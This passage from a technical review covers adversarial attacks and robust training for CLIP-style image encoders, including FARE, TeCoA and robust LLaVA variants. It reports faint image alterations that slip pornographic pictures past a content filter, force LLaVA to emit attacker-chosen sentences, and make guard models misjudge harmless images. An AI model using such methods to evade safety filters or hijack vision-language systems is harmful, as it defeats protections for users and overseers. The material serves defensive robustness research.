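The robust metrics scored 19 to 27% on BAPPS under attack, while guessing would score 50%, so the attacker reversed most of their correct choices. BAPPS compares two distorted copies of the same patch. Both may be so close to the original that a small change reverses which one the metric ranks as closer.

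A metric can rank images well and still produce misleading matches. DreamSim agrees with people most often on NIGHTS, yet faint changes to the images reverse nearly all its choices. Human choices between existing images test whether a metric ranks them correctly, whereas feature matching searches for an image that the metric rates as nearly identical to the target. The robust encoders' scores on attacked triplets are better evidence about such matches, but they cover only changes within a small size limit.

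What counts as similar also depends on the task. In THINGS, another dataset, the task is to pick the odd one out of three objects. The FARE version of CLIP did best there, followed by the original CLIP, while all the metrics fitted to NIGHTS did notably worse. Reznik and colleagues caution more generally, based on their work on robust classifiers, that images optimised with a network can affect people as intended even if the network's categorisations only partly match theirs.

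Croce and colleagues also tested image search, using a filter that gives each picture the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. They altered pornographic pictures by up to 8/255, twice the training budget, to bring their representations closer to those of harmless ones. The share the filter caught fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with the standard CLIP, and from 92.2% to 75.0% with the FARE version.

Attacks in the opposite direction worked better against the robust encoder, raising the share of harmless pictures that the filter flagged as pornographic from 7.2% to 34.2%. So robust training makes it much harder to move a picture close to pictures of another class, but doesn't prevent it. Getting close to any picture of another class is also far easier than matching a particular one.

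### Training the representation instead of the label

TeCoA treats the encoder as a classifier. It turns each ImageNet class name into a short text, computes the cosine similarity between the text's representation and the image's, and uses these similarities as class scores. Training then lowers the usual classification loss on attacked images. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, describe two drawbacks:

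- The training considers only the ImageNet class names, so it can distort how images relate to any other text.
- Cosine similarity ignores the length of a representation. Training can therefore stretch or shrink representations without changing the loss, but a vision-language model uses the unscaled numbers and may stop working properly.

Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. If R₀ is the original encoder and R the one in training, the loss for an image x is

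max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖R(z) − R₀(x)‖₂²

The attacker looks for the altered version z of an image x whose representation is furthest from the original encoder's representation of x, and training moves the representation of z back toward it. Since z can also be the unaltered image, a low loss also keeps the representations of clean images close to the original ones. Systems built on the original encoder can then use the new one without retraining.

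Training on labels leaves the representation free to move in some directions, but FARE penalises movement in every direction. Suppose that it keeps every permitted alteration of both the source and the target within a distance t of the original representations. Then no permitted alteration z of the source can get closer to the target than this:

‖R(z) − R(xₜ)‖₂ ≥ ‖R₀(xₛ) − R₀(xₜ)‖₂ − 2t

If the original encoder puts the two photographs 10 apart and t is 1, an altered source stays at least 8 from the target. Training on labels doesn't guarantee this protection against faint matches. But the protection applies only to alterations within the budget and to images on which FARE achieves a small t.

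FARE also can't correct cases where the original CLIP wrongly gives two unaltered photographs almost the same representation, because it trains the new encoder to do the same. The resemblance between matched images and their targets must therefore come partly from what CLIP had already learned, with robust training removing the faint patterns that would otherwise produce a match without that resemblance.

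Schlarmann and colleagues prove that when CLIP's representation of an image changes only slightly, its cosine similarity to any caption also changes only slightly. If the representation has length 10 and moves by 1, the similarity changes by at most 0.2. They fine-tuned CLIP for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used for its original training. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on 13 other datasets, where CLIP chooses among class names without further training.

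| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | Other datasets | Others, attacked at 2/255 | Others, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

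TeCoA does better on the classes it trained on, while FARE keeps about seven points more of CLIP's accuracy on other datasets. With the larger budget, FARE does this without losing robustness on those datasets.

The benefit carried over to LLaVA. Attacks of 4/255 made LLaVA output a sentence of the attacker's choice in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP, and in none with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. But the robust representation seems to have lost some detail. In a test of identifying which objects were in a picture, LLaVA's F1 score (out of 100) fell from 84.5 with the original CLIP to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA.

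### Robust training on more data

Later work suggests that ImageNet is too narrow for this kind of training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attacks web images and trains CLIP to match them with their own captions. This improved robustness over earlier fine-tuning methods, while using the same type of loss on ImageNet alone did not, so the gain seems to depend on the captioned web images and not just on the loss. However, the attack budget was small. At 1/255, a mid-sized CLIP correctly classified 33.6% of attacked images, averaged over 14 datasets.

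Other papers change what the representation must stay close to. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one encoder with text and another to keep representations stable, and aligns their representations with those of a third. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) replaces class names with richer descriptions, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also guides training with more informative text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) combines a FARE image encoder with a robust text encoder, because a search can also fail if small changes in wording move the text's representation.

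In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP adversarially from the start on about a billion web images. CLIP normally learns to pick the right caption for each image in a batch. Here, it learned to do this on images altered to make it prefer the wrong captions. The resulting encoder correctly classified 60.0% of ImageNet photographs attacked at 4/255, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. On ObjectNet, a harder collection of everyday objects, the figures were 42.9%, 13.1% and 9.7%.

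The new encoder was also better at finding the right caption for an unaltered photograph, scoring 68.4% on a standard collection, compared with 45.9% for FARE and 58.0% for a standard CLIP. It is larger than the others and takes bigger images, so the improvement can't be due to the training method alone. The search tests used only unaltered images, so they don't show how well its similarity scores resist attack.

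In the same work, Wang and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA with adversarial training in both its encoder and its language stage, and visible writing appeared in the pictures. This recalls the matching experiments because the attack had to draw something meaningful, as it did with robust classifiers. But writing can link two pictures that look nothing alike. For example, a photograph of a dog with the word "crab" across it shares the idea of a crab with a photograph of one, even though the animals are different. These attacks targeted LLaVA's answers rather than a representation, so they don't show whether a robust CLIP would score those two pictures as a close match.

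Robust classifiers can also supply representations to vision-language models. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, looked for a single matrix W that turns a robust classifier's representation into CLIP's, by minimising

average of ‖R_CLIP(x) − W R_robust(x)‖₂²

over ImageNet photographs. They then compared the converted representations with CLIP's text representations, to classify images attacked at 1/255. For a ResNet-101 and a mid-sized transformer, both trained only on ImageNet, accuracy fell below 60% on every dataset. Two much larger transformers kept their robustness. It would be wrong to conclude that size alone brings robust representations closer to CLIP's, because the large transformers had trained on web data with CLIP's text encoder as their classifier.

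The larger encoders also improved LLaVA's captions under attack. The table reports CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption matches human-written ones.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Unaltered images | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 117.3 | 54.5 | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| Largest encoder of Malik and colleagues | 110.4 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 47.1 |

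Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with the new encoder, whereas FARE only replaces the old one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the language model adapting to robust representations.

### Unrelated images in standard transformers

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, tested feature matching on ImageBind, a model that represents images, text and other kinds of data in one shared space. Its image encoder is a large CLIP transformer that outputs 1,024 numbers. They made invisible changes to pictures so that the pictures' representations matched those of unrelated targets. ImageBind then put each altered picture in the target's class. The method also worked when they started from random images, and on other transformers, including BEiT, DeiT and Swin.

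These results are for standard encoders, and the evidence is mainly example images. They extend Sabour and colleagues' 2015 findings on Caffenet to transformers.

Salman and colleagues explain the matches with the Jacobian. Very small steps in most directions leave the 1,024 outputs unchanged, but steps in a few directions change them very quickly. The directions that the matching search chose changed the outputs about 100 times as fast as random directions did, and about 10,000 times as fast as directions that should have had no effect.

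They conclude that the meaning such representations carry is fundamentally limited. Only part of their explanation applies to robust encoders. These encoders also have many directions in which changing the image doesn't affect its representation, but adversarial training is meant to remove the directions in which a tiny change affects it greatly. Those sensitive directions are what allow a barely visible change to make one image's representation match another's. Salman and colleagues suggest that the Jacobian could help assess a model's robustness. Measuring it for CLIP before and after FARE would show how much the training reduces this sensitivity.

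### Systems already in use

Feature matching still works against the image encoders of current vision-language systems. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that faint changes to harmless pictures made guard models, which screen requests to other AI systems, reject the pictures as unsafe. Matching a single unsafe picture was unreliable because the guard's decision also depended on the user's text. A match in the encoder therefore doesn't always change the system's final answer.

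The same weakness can be used to protect people, as in *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* (Niccoli, Becattini and Seidenari, 2026), which subtly alters photographs so that systems that locate pictures by comparing representations place them somewhere else. *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (2024) applies the idea of Salman and colleagues to navigation, where a mistaken match could send a robot the wrong way.
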